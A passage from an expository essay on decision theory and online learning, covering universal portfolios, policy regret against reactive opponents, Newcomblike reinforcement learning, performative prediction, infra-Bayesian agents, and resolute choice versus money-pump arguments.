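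### Kelly betting without known probabilities

Thomas Cover's *Universal Portfolios* (1991) describes a way to invest without knowing any probabilities. To use it on a coin at even odds, the bettor divides her money equally among very many funds. Each fund has its own number b between 0 and 1, and in every round it bets a share b of its money on heads and the rest on tails. The two bets partly cancel, so a fund with b = 0.6 in effect stakes 20 per cent on heads, which is the Kelly stake for the usual coin. She never moves money between funds. The funds whose b suits the coin grow fastest, so they come to hold most of her money.

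After n tosses with H heads, each dollar in a fund has become 2ⁿ · b^H · (1 − b)^(n−H) dollars. If the funds cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, her total per starting dollar is the average of these amounts,

2ⁿ / ((n + 1) · C(n, H)),

where C(n, H) is the number of ways to arrange H heads among n tosses. In the next round, the funds together bet a share (H + 1)/(n + 2) of her money on heads. She therefore starts with no net stake, and if the first toss lands heads, she stakes a third of her wealth on heads in the second round.

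Cover's method guarantees her at least 1/(n + 1) as much money as the best fund. C(n, H) · b^H · (1 − b)^(n−H) can't be more than one, because it is the probability of exactly H heads in n flips of a coin with bias b. The best fund therefore has at most 2ⁿ / C(n, H) per starting dollar, which is n + 1 times her own total. Her growth rate is below the best fund's by at most ln(n + 1)/n, which approaches zero as n increases.

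| Tosses | Heads | Best fixed share, chosen in hindsight | Universal portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 60 | 7.49 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 556 million | 21.6 million |

The amounts are multiples of her starting wealth. Learning is expensive at first, since she loses 9 per cent of her money in a run of 100 tosses that would have made a Kelly bettor rich. The guarantee is also only relative to the best fixed share. If the coin is fair, that share is zero, and she loses most of her money while learning this.

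The guarantee holds for every sequence of tosses, even one an enemy chose to hurt the bettor. But it assumes that her bets don't change the tosses or the odds. An investor who uses the method must likewise assume that her trades don't move prices.

Suppose she uses it with the bookmaker who closes an account after any stake above 10 per cent. Her second stake is a third of her wealth, so he closes her account after two rounds. She can't bet after that, so if she takes his behaviour as given, no fixed share would have earned her anything more. But if she had staked 10 per cent on heads every time, he would have kept the account open, and 600 heads in 1,000 tosses would have multiplied her money by about 3.4 million.

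### Two kinds of regret

The bettor's two comparisons correspond to two definitions of *regret*, the amount by which an agent falls short of some alternative. Let r_t(a₁, …, a_t) be the payoff in round t, which may depend on every action so far. After T rounds,

ordinary regret = max over a of Σ r_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, a) − Σ r_t(a₁, …, a_t),

policy regret = max over a of Σ r_t(a, …, a) − Σ r_t(a₁, …, a_t).

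Ordinary regret compares the agent's performance with that of the best fixed action, holding the environment's past behaviour constant. Policy regret compares it with how the agent would have performed if it had followed another policy from the start, here the policy of always taking action a. Arora, Dekel and Tewari introduced the term in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012). They point out that ordinary regret is calculated as if the opponent would still react to the agent's real actions even when the agent played different ones.

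The two definitions lead to opposite conclusions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous action. The table covers 100 rounds.

| Policy | Total payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
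|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. No other fixed action would have earned more against the moves tit-for-tat made, so the defector has no ordinary regret. The cooperator gets 3 a round but has a large ordinary regret, because defecting against an opponent who cooperated 100 times would have earned 500.

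Any learner that keeps its average ordinary regret near zero must defect in nearly every round here. Each time it cooperates, its regret for not defecting rises by 2 if the opponent cooperated and by 1 if he defected. It therefore earns about 1 a round.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. In general it doesn't, as the cooperator in the table shows. Arora and colleagues add that an algorithm can reduce its ordinary regret by making the alternatives worse. For example, if the opponent responds to some action by making every option equally terrible in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating that action does badly but has almost no ordinary regret.

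A different standard leads to the same problem. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 1997) studies an agent that assigns no probabilities to its environment's behaviour. The agent's goal is to earn at least a certain fraction of the best payoff available in each round. If the agent can see the environment's past moves, a partly random policy can meet this standard in nearly every round, whatever the environment does. In the prisoner's dilemma (with a point added to each payoff, because the model requires positive payoffs), only defection meets it.

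### Learning how an opponent responds

A learner has to cooperate long enough to see tit-for-tat respond before it can discover that cooperation brings a higher payoff. De Farias and Megiddo base an algorithm on this idea in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. The learner starts with a list of strategies. It usually follows the one with the highest average payoff so far, but it sometimes picks one at random, with a probability that falls over time. It follows a strategy for one round the first time it picks it, two rounds the second time, and so on. It judges each strategy only by the payoffs it received while following it.

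Suppose the list contains "always cooperate" and "always defect". If the learner has just been defecting, n rounds of cooperation earn 0 in the first round and 3 in each of the others, an average of 3 − 3/n. If it has just been cooperating, n rounds of defection earn 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, an average of 1 + 4/n. Defection therefore has the higher average in trials of up to three rounds, and cooperation does in longer trials. Since the trials keep getting longer, the learner ends up cooperating.

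De Farias and Megiddo prove that their algorithm's long-run average payoff is at least as high as that of the best strategy on the list, provided that the opponent is *flexible*. An opponent is flexible if, when the learner follows a strategy for long enough, the learner's average payoff approaches the same limit whatever happened before, and does so reasonably fast. Tit-for-tat is flexible because it responds only to the previous round. An opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever isn't flexible, and the learner can discover this only by defecting.

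Without flexibility, the algorithm still does as well in the long run as each strategy did in the rounds when the learner followed it. This guarantee is weak against the unforgiving opponent, since cooperation earns nothing once he has stopped cooperating. Farias and Megiddo (2004) later argue in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* that environments which respond to actions require a more careful balance between trying strategies and using them.

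Arora and colleagues use a similar method to limit policy regret after a given number of rounds. They assume that the opponent's response depends only on the present action and the m actions before it. The learner divides T rounds into batches of τ rounds and repeats one action throughout each batch. It then passes the batch's average result to an ordinary learning algorithm, which treats the batch as a single round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent's response depends only on the repeated action, so the learner gets the same results as if it had always taken that action.

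If the ordinary algorithm's regret after J rounds is at most R(J), and losses lie between 0 and 1, the policy regret is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The middle term covers the rounds at the start of each batch when the opponent is still responding to earlier actions. Longer batches shrink this term but give the learner fewer batches to learn from. For standard algorithms, R(J) grows as the square root of J, so the best batch length grows as T^(1/3) and the bound as T^(2/3). Policy regret per round therefore approaches zero.

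The agent may learn slowly. For tit-for-tat, with payoffs rescaled to fit the theorem, the bound after a million rounds is about 0.21 points per round, so the learner earns at least 2.79 on average. After 1,000 rounds the bound is about 2.1 points per round, which guarantees less than always defecting would earn. The learner may do better than the bound, and Arora and colleagues say they don't know whether a smaller bound is possible.

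### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep its policy regret low against every opponent if the opponent's memory has no limit. A learner with two options must choose one of them in the first round with a probability of at least one half. An opponent can cause a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner starts with that action, and no loss otherwise. The learner then loses at least half a point per round on average, while a constant policy of taking the other action would have lost nothing. Its ordinary regret is zero, because its actions after the first round don't affect its losses.

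This opponent can be a fixed rule rather than an enemy who studies the learner. For example, suppose some bookmakers permanently ban anyone whose first bet is on heads, others ban anyone whose first bet is on tails, and every new customer must bet on one or the other. If a bettor starts with heads with probability p, the first type bans her with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so at least one type bans her with probability one half or more. She can't learn which type she faces until she has bet, and by then she may already be permanently banned.

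De Farias and Megiddo give a version in which the learner has more than one chance to go wrong. In their game, the learner wins 1 if its choice of heads or tails differs from the opponent's, and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent has a secret string of s choices. If the learner's first s choices match the string, the opponent plays tails forever, and the learner can win every round by playing heads. Otherwise the opponent plays at random forever, and the learner can only break even on average. Nothing in the first s rounds reveals the string, so for s = 20 a learner has about one chance in a million of matching it.

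An agent that assigns prior probabilities to these environments can still choose the policy that is best on average under its prior. If the bettor thinks that 90 per cent of bookmakers ban customers for starting with heads, she should start with tails. That policy does badly with the other 10 per cent, and no policy does well with every bookmaker.

Positive results about learning therefore assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Limited memory and flexibility both ensure this, and Arora and colleagues cite a proof by Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter that environments which allow rapid recovery are learnable in the long run. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that success at certain prediction tasks requires an agent to have an approximate model of its environment. The proof makes a similar assumption, that the agent can get from any state to any other, which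 fails if the agent can go bankrupt or be permanently banned.

### When rewards depend on the policy

Even when every mistake is reversible, a learner can go wrong if the environment responds to its policy as well as its actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving turns out better. Once the maker has all its cars drive carefully, other drivers learn that these cars always give way and start cutting in front of them. The daily experiment measured only the effect of careful actions, not the effect of the careful policy that the maker then adopted.

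Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate the average reward of each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes only the opaque box. One-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. Whatever p is, the learner finds that two-boxing pays 5 more, so it shifts towards two-boxing until p is near zero and it earns about 5. The average reward of the whole policy is

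p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

so always one-boxing would earn 10.

They prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. A ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in policy have small effects, but it may be bad.

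| Problem | Ratifiable policies (average reward) | Best policy (average reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box (5) | One-box (10) |
| Death in Damascus: choose between two cities and earn 10 by avoiding Death, who knows the policy | Choose each city half the time (5) | The same (5) |
| Coordination: the other player uses the same policy, and both get 2 for matching on A or 1 for matching on B | Always A (2), always B (1), A a third of the time (0.67) | Always A (2) |

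The learner may also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't choose each city half the time, so it keeps switching between them. A learner that adjusts its probabilities gradually often settles on a mixture, but Bell and colleagues construct a problem in which it doesn't. They suspect that it also fails to settle in a game of rock-paper-scissors where a win earns 1 point, a loss subtracts 10, and the opponent uses the agent's own probabilities. Choosing each option a third of the time is ratifiable but loses 3 points per round on average. Always choosing rock would produce only draws, but a learner that did this would soon discover that paper beats rock and switch.

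One remedy is to estimate the value of policies instead of actions. If the agent one-boxes throughout one long period and two-boxes throughout another, it finds that the first policy earns 10 and the second earns 5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners arrive at the best policy among those they consider. This approach is difficult because there can be so many policies. With two actions in each of 20 states, there are more than a million, not counting those that choose at random.

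Testing policies this way also assumes that the environment responds only to the policy the agent is currently using. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows the environment to respond to what the agent would do after any other history. One of its environments runs a copy of the agent to find out what the agent would do if all its past rewards had been zero. It then rewards the agent for doing the same, so an agent that changes its behaviour in response to rewards earns less.

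### Stable and optimal choices

Forecasts can change what they forecast. If a bank thinks a customer may not repay a loan, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative and separates two aims a forecaster might have. A forecasting rule is *stable* if no other rule would have a lower error on the outcomes that this rule produces. It is *optimal* if it has the lowest error when each rule is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce.

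Their worked example about a biased coin also fits the bank. Suppose half its customers have good records and half have bad ones. The bank forecasts a repayment probability of 0.5 + θ for the good group and 0.5 − θ for the bad group, and the true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. If the bank treats the latest outcomes as fixed, the best new value of θ is 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from 0.2, θ moves to 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. That value is stable because the bank forecasts 75 per cent repayment for the good group and 75 per cent of them repay.

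The average squared error of a rule on its own outcomes is

0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²,

which is lowest at θ = 1/3. The optimal forecast for the good group is therefore 83 per cent, although only 77 per cent repay. The bank accepts being slightly wrong because the higher forecast makes the outcomes easier to predict. Its error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. (Whether a bank should want this is another matter, since the same rule makes more customers with bad records default.)

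The bank reaches the stable value by repeatedly choosing the best response to the environment it last saw. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges if the error function curves enough and the outcomes don't respond too strongly to the rule. They also show that the stable and optimal rules are close together under similar conditions.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the only stable choice can be the worst one, even where repeated retraining reliably leads to it. Suppose a shop opens for a fraction θ of the week and earns θz − θ²/2, where z is the demand for its goods. Customers get used to visiting when the shop is open more, so demand settles at z = 0.75θ. If the owner takes last month's demand as given, her best choice is θ = z. Starting from θ = 1, she therefore cuts θ to 0.75, then 0.56, and so on towards zero, where she earns nothing. If she had kept θ fixed,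 she would have earned 0.25θ², which is highest when the shop is open all week.

The central bank in the previous section has the same problem. If it aims for k = 2 and keeps responding to the public's latest expectation, its inflation rate rises from 0 to 1, then to 1.5, and approaches the stable rate of 2, although the optimal rate is zero. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) compares performative prediction to Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it.

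Researchers have extended these ideas to agents that make a series of choices. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines performative reinforcement learning as a setting where both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states depend on the policy in use. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work looked only for stable policies, and aims to find the optimal one instead.

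Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks how much a learner can achieve if the environment may respond to its policy in any way, including abruptly. A stable policy may not exist in that case, so Mandal lets the learner draw a policy at random from a mixture for each episode. The mixture is *globally stable* if no alternative policy would do better on average in the environments that the policies in the mixture produce. As with ordinary regret, this comparison ignores how the environment would have reacted to the alternative, so a globally stable mixture can still be much worse than the optimal policy.

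Even a mixture cannot always achieve global stability. Mandal constructs a decision problem in which every mixture falls short by at least a fixed amount. For forecasting, Gabriele Farina and Juan Perdomo had shown that mixtures can achieve stability without any limit on how the outcomes respond. In decision problems, a learner can always achieve *local stability*, which weights possible improvements by how often the current policy visits each state, so a large improvement counts for almost nothing if it requires reaching states the agent rarely visits.

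Mandal's algorithm shrinks the gap from local stability in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. It gets close to global stability if the probabilities of moving between states vary little between policies. If the learner sees only the results of the policies it tries, some gap remains however long it learns.

### Planning for the worst environment

The usual guarantees for an agent that learns by updating probabilities hold only if its hypotheses include the true environment or something very close to it. An agent that is part of a complicated world may have no such hypothesis. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, replaces single hypotheses with sets of them. The agent scores a policy by its expected value under the worst hypothesis in a set, then chooses the policy with the highest score.

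A worst-case score can make an agent abandon its plans. Suppose an agent sees a signal with probability ½ and then chooses between X and Y. If it sees no signal, it receives a payment without choosing.

| Hypothesis | X after the signal | Y after the signal | Payment without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 20 |

Before the signal, a plan to choose X is worth 5 under the first hypothesis and 10 under the second, so its worst case is 5. A plan to choose Y is worth 2 and 12, so its worst case is 2. The agent therefore plans to choose X. But if it sees the signal and then ignores the payment, X's worst case is 0 and Y's is 4, so it switches to Y. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this switch by keeping, for each hypothesis, the value of the branches that the observation has ruled out. The agent still adds 10 points to the value of each action under the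 second hypothesis, so it chooses X as planned.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) reports what it describes as the first working implementation. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One gives 1 point with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 machine also has a small chance (1 per cent, judging by the reported regret) of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, and plans for the worst case. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky and maximises its expected points.

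| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Regret here means the expected points lost compared with the best policy for the true world. Caution protects an agent whose probabilities would have been badly wrong, but a cautious agent does no better than a Bayesian agent with the right probabilities. When most worlds are safe, the cautious agent loses about 40 points because it keeps playing the worse machine. Always playing the better machine would lose 960 points in one world out of a hundred, or 9.6 on average, so an agent that maximises expected points should take the risk.

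Aryal and colleagues also test their agent on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds 1 dollar, and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The agent correctly one-boxes when the predictor's accuracy is above 55 per cent. But they give it the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn and no worst case to consider. It succeeds because it ranks whole policies by expected value.

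The implementation covers only problems with a single state, so it can't yet represent an action that rules out later options. Aryal and colleagues also report that their bound on regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Worst-case scoring can't solve the problem of the two types of bookmaker either. A bettor who considers only the worst case will toss a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and either type of bookmaker will ban her half the time.

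## Should an agent carry out a policy when another action now looks better?

A bettor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gets 200 dollars. If it lands tails, she chooses between a sure 100 dollars and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of 200 dollars. Nobody predicts her choice. She follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², so she squares the probability of getting at least a given payoff.

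Before the toss, a plan to gamble after tails gives her 200 dollars with a total probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and it scores

200 × 0.85² = 144.5.

A plan to take the sure money gives her at least 100 dollars for certain and 200 with probability one half, and it scores

100 + 100 × 0.5² = 125.

So she plans to gamble. But once the coin lands tails, the gamble scores 200 × 0.7² = 98, and the sure 100 dollars looks better. Her tastes haven't changed, and she had planned for tails. Her plan's score was affected by what she would have won after heads, which no longer counts once the coin lands tails. With this scoring rule, the same reversal occurs whenever the gamble's chance of success is between about 58 and 71 per cent. A bettor who maximises expected dollars would choose the gamble both before and after the toss.

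### What each kind of chooser does

| Chooser | Plan before the toss | Action after tails | Score of what she will actually do | Most she would pay to bind herself to gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Gamble | Takes the 100 | 125 | Nothing, because she expects to gamble anyway |
| Sophisticated | Take the 100 | Takes the 100 | 125 | 19.50 |
| Resolute | Gamble | Gambles | 144.5 | Nothing, because she will gamble anyway |

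The sophisticated chooser's limit is 144.5 − 125 = 19.50, because a fee she pays whatever happens lowers the score by exactly that amount.

A trader can take money from the naive chooser. Suppose the chooser starts with a contract that gives her the sure 100 dollars after tails. Before the toss, she pays 10 dollars to exchange it for the gamble. If the coin lands tails, she pays another dollar to change back. She ends with 190 dollars after heads or 89 after tails, when she could have had 200 or 100 by keeping the first contract.

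The sophisticated chooser foresees the second exchange and refuses the first. But she will pay, say, 15 dollars for a device that makes her gamble after tails, although she could do so for free. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, a series of offers in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for nothing, even though it knew all the offers in advance. *On The Independence Axiom* described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps, but its author later added a note withdrawing the claim.

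In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) uses a decision with this structure to argue that the preferences themselves are irrational. He assumes that a rational agent never follows a plan if it prefers the prospect of another plan open to it at that moment. The bettor can't avoid doing so, because she prefers another plan before the toss if she is going to take the 100 dollars, and after tails if she is going to gamble. Gustafsson also assumes that rational preferences never force anyone to break a requirement of rationality, so he concludes that hers are not rational. The argument makes few other assumptions, but a resolute chooser will reject the first one, because she thinks the comparison before the toss settles what to do after it.

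### Hammond's theorem

Hammond's 1988 theorem generalises the bettor's difficulty. It concerns *decision trees*, diagrams that show every choice and chance event in a problem in order. Its main premises are as follows.

- The agent has a way of behaving in every finite tree that one can build from the possible results.
- At any point in a tree, the agent behaves as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
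- If two trees make the same lotteries over final results available, the agent's behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both.
- Every branch at a chance event has a positive probability.

An agent that meets these conditions must have complete and transitive preferences that satisfy the independence axiom. If its preferences are also continuous in the probabilities, it maximises expected utility.

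To see how the proof works, suppose the bettor has to choose before the toss and can't change her mind. She picks the gamble, since 144.5 is more than 125. The original tree makes the same two lotteries available, so by the third premise she must gamble there too. But after tails, the rest of the original tree is a plain choice between 100 dollars and a gamble that scores 98. By the second premise, she must then take the 100 dollars, which contradicts the requirement to gamble.

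Naive and sophisticated choosers violate the third premise because what they end up with depends on whether they choose before or after the toss. A resolute chooser violates the second because she gambles after tails, even though she would take the $100 if there had been no toss. An agent that maximises expected utility satisfies both premises.

The theorem would be useless without the premise about positive probabilities, because the agent would have to be indifferent between everything. An agent's choice on a branch with zero probability doesn't affect the overall lottery, so the third premise would allow any choice there. By the second premise, the agent could then make any choice in the same problem when it isn't part of a larger one.

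Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the theorem for agents who want to avoid results they could have foreseen regretting. He borrows Leonard Savage's example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. The man then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Savage used the story to explain why he had come to regard his own choices in the Allais paradox as a mistake. A follower of Buchak can agree that the man shouldn't buy the radio and still reject the comparison. The man gets the same radio at the same price whether he buys it with the car or later, while the bettor cares about the spread of her whole prospect, which the toss changes.

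Weaker requirements lead to weaker conclusions. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, defend three conditions on behaviour in decision trees and show that each is equivalent to *betweenness*. This property implies that an agent who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and a random mixture of the two. The bettor fails even this test. She is indifferent between a sure 50 dollars and an even chance of 200, which also scores 50. But if a coin decides which of the two she gets, the score is

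50 × 0.75² + 150 × 0.25² = 37.5.

So she would pay up to 12.50 dollars to avoid leaving the choice to a coin, although she doesn't mind which option she gets.

### McClennen's defence and Gustafsson's dilemma

McClennen defends resolute choice on practical grounds. A resolute chooser can carry out her plan without paying to bind herself, as a sophisticated chooser has to. Suppose the sophisticated bettor pays 19 dollars to bind herself, and the coin lands tails. Her gamble then scores 98 − 19 = 79, while the same gamble scores 98 for a resolute bettor. The resolute bettor is better off both before and after the toss, so her later self has no reason to envy the sophisticated bettor.

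Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, rejects a defence of this kind. The defence compares the gamble with what the bettor would have had if she had never adopted the plan, but after tails her actual alternative is 100 dollars, which she prefers. He argues that if she still prefers the 100 dollars, she acts against a preference that is supposed to include everything she cares about. If adopting the plan has changed her preference, she escapes the money pump only by giving up the preferences she was trying to defend.

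He also examines ways of avoiding the choice between the two.

| What adopting the plan might do | What happens after tails | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the ability to depart from it | She can't take the 100 | People can still abandon their plans, and self-binding is an extra option that the original problem doesn't offer |
| Create a second-order preference for being steadfast | She overrides her preference for the 100 | Her overall preferences should already include this |
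| Make keeping the plan part of the result | She prefers "gambling as planned" to "100 after backing out" | Her reasons for the plan have lapsed, so she has no reason to value keeping it |
| Settle only the choices where she has no preference | She takes the 100 | It doesn't help in a case like this one |

The third row is the most promising for McClennen, who held that a resolute agent's preferences at the moment of choice already reflect the plan. On this view, the bettor ranked whole policies and never simply preferred 100 dollars to the gamble. Her ranking is the same after tails as before, so she neither acts against her preferences nor changes them.

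But the same bettor takes the 100 dollars if someone offers her the choice with no toss beforehand. To treat the two situations differently, she has to care about the 200 dollars she would have won after heads. Gustafsson thinks this is like caring about money one has already lost. He relies on a principle that two results count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, and he admits that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. His dilemma therefore depends on a view about what it is reasonable to care about. Critics of that view can point to cases where there are other reasons to keep to a plan. In Gauthier's harvest story, the neighbour has already helped because he believed an assurance. Nobody has relied on the bettor's plan to gamble, so her case for keeping it is weaker.

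The money-pump arguments also depend on the premise that only what can still happen affects whether a choice is rational. A resolute chooser rejects this premise, so the arguments can't refute her without a separate defence of it, which the dilemma is meant to provide.

Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, raises a different objection to rules like the bettor's. Suppose a woman who squares probabilities thinks that a tennis player has one chance in three of winning. Someone will offer her a bet that pays 10 pounds if the player wins, at a price equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 pounds. Once she hears the price, she will accept if it is below 10 × (1/3)² = 1.11 pounds. But before she hears it, her rule values that policy at about −0.07 pounds and never betting at zero, so she would not want someone with her own beliefs and attitude to risk to decide for her. Pettigrew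 calls such a theory self-undermining, and shows that expected utility theory never is.

Here she wants her later self to be more cautious, whereas the bettor with the coin wants hers to be bolder. A resolute chooser can handle both cases by picking a policy in advance and sticking to it. Pettigrew lists this as one possible reply. Another is that an occasional sure loss may be acceptable if the rule does well elsewhere. In one of his examples, a very cautious agent, who cubes probabilities, may face a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit of 1 pound, and it turns both down. But it is equally likely to face a pair that win or lose together, and it can't tell which pair it faces when it sees the first bet. By its own scoring rule, declining every bet is the best policy. Its separate choices agree with that policy, so it doesn't need to be resolute.

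### Do Kelly bettors need to be resolute?

*On The Independence Axiom* claims that agents who maximise long-run growth are naturally resolute. They evaluate a whole sequence of bets, choose the strategy with the highest growth rate and carry it out, so they don't depart from their plan in the way a money pump requires.

The last part is true, but resoluteness doesn't explain it. On the 60 per cent coin, a Kelly bettor plans to stake a fifth of her wealth in every round. If she forgets the plan after 50 rounds and recalculates the best stake, she still arrives at a fifth. She would show resoluteness only if she stuck to the plan when a fresh calculation gave a different stake.

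The choice between 100 dollars and the gamble doesn't provide such a case. Suppose a bettor with logarithmic utility already has 100 dollars. After tails, taking the sure money gives her an expected utility of ln 200 = 5.298, and gambling gives her

0.7 ln 300 + 0.3 ln 100 = 5.374.

When she faces the choice, gambling is better by 0.076. Before the toss, it is better by half as much, because she has only a 50% chance of facing the choice. She prefers to gamble in both cases, so she gains nothing by committing in advance.

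A bettor who ranks policies by median wealth, by contrast, can be tempted to abandon her plan. Suppose she has 100 dollars and two tosses of the 60 per cent coin. One of her best plans is to stake everything on the first toss and nothing on the second, which leaves her with 200 dollars 60 per cent of the time. But if the first toss lands heads, staking everything again has a median of 400 dollars, so she is tempted to do it. Staking everything on both tosses leaves her with money only 36 per cent of the time, so the median of that policy is zero. She could avoid this outcome by resolving to keep to her plan, or by foreseeing the temptation and staking everything on the second toss only.

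### Infinitely many decisions

An agent can also regret a series of choices that were each best when it made them, even if it maximises expected utility. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne describe an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. He offers Eve the pieces one at a time, and each offer takes half as long as the one before, so the offers end after a finite time. She likes apple, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is far worse for her than going without apple.

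Taking any given piece is better than refusing it, whatever she does with the others. If she takes finitely many of the others, one more won't get her expelled. If she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the extra piece. So she takes them all and is expelled from Eden. If she could bind herself at the start, she could take the first thousand pieces and stop.

Looking ahead doesn't help her, because refusing this piece gains her nothing if she expects to take all the later ones whatever she does now. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses an infinite series of trades where foresight does help. Each trade gives the agent more money, and refusing one ends the series with what the agent has so far. An agent that accepts them all must give everything back and pay a penalty. Always accepting can't be rational here, because an agent that expected to do that would refuse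 the first trade and avoid the penalty. *Money-Pump Arguments* tentatively suggests keeping what one started with, since no later stopping point has anything special in its favour. This avoids a loss but gives up money the agent could have had.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argue that if a rule leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule, so they don't blame Eve's decision theory. Eve at different moments is like a group of people who would all gain from an agreement that none of them can enforce.

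Christopher Meacham replied in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) that this principle implies too much. A causal agent does badly in Newcomb's problem, but it would bind itself to one-boxing beforehand if it could. The principle therefore implies that the agent's poor results are no objection to causal theory, which would settle a debate that seemed unrelated to infinite series. Meacham suggests rejecting the principle. He also discusses a rule under which an agent acts as it would initially have wanted to bind itself to act, whether or not it ever had the chance. This rule is very close to updateless choice, and he reached it from within academic philosophy.

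### A sure loss for causal theory

In a problem with only two steps, causal theory can also recommend a sequence of choices that is certain to lose. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) traces such losses to a change in how the agent treats its own choice. Before the agent acts, causal theory ignores what the action would indicate about things the agent can't affect. Once the agent has acted, it treats the action as ordinary evidence in its next decision.

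In a small version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds 10 dollars, the opaque box holds 100 or nothing, and the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time. After choosing but before opening anything, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that the predictor was right wins 25 dollars or loses 75, and a bet that the predictor was wrong wins 75 or loses 25.

| Choice and bet | Total if the opaque box is full | Total if it is empty |
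|---|---|---|
| Both boxes, bet on the predictor | 35 | 35 |
| Both boxes, bet against him | 185 | −15 |
| One box, bet on him | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet against him | 75 | 75 |

A causal agent that considers only the first choice takes both boxes for the extra 10 dollars. That choice is evidence that the predictor expected it to take both, so the agent then bets that he was right, which gains 5 dollars on average. These two choices guarantee it 35 dollars, although a different pair would have guaranteed 75.

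Looking ahead may not help. The agent knows that it will bet on the predictor after either choice. If it expects to take both boxes, it thinks the opaque box is probably empty, so it values taking one box at 0.2 × 125 − 0.8 × 75 = −35 dollars and takes both. It finds taking one box better, at 85 dollars against 35 for taking both, only if it starts out confident that it will take one.

An agent that expects to take both boxes would pay up to 40 dollars to bind itself to taking one box and betting against the predictor. Without a binding, it would abandon this plan after taking one box, because it would then conclude that the predictor had probably foreseen that choice, and would bet on him instead. A defender of causal theory can again blame the agent's inability to bind itself, but here the agent needs binding only because it starts to count its own action as evidence after the first step.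 Ahmed concludes that causal theory is wrong to ignore that evidence earlier.

### Do policies and actions answer different questions?

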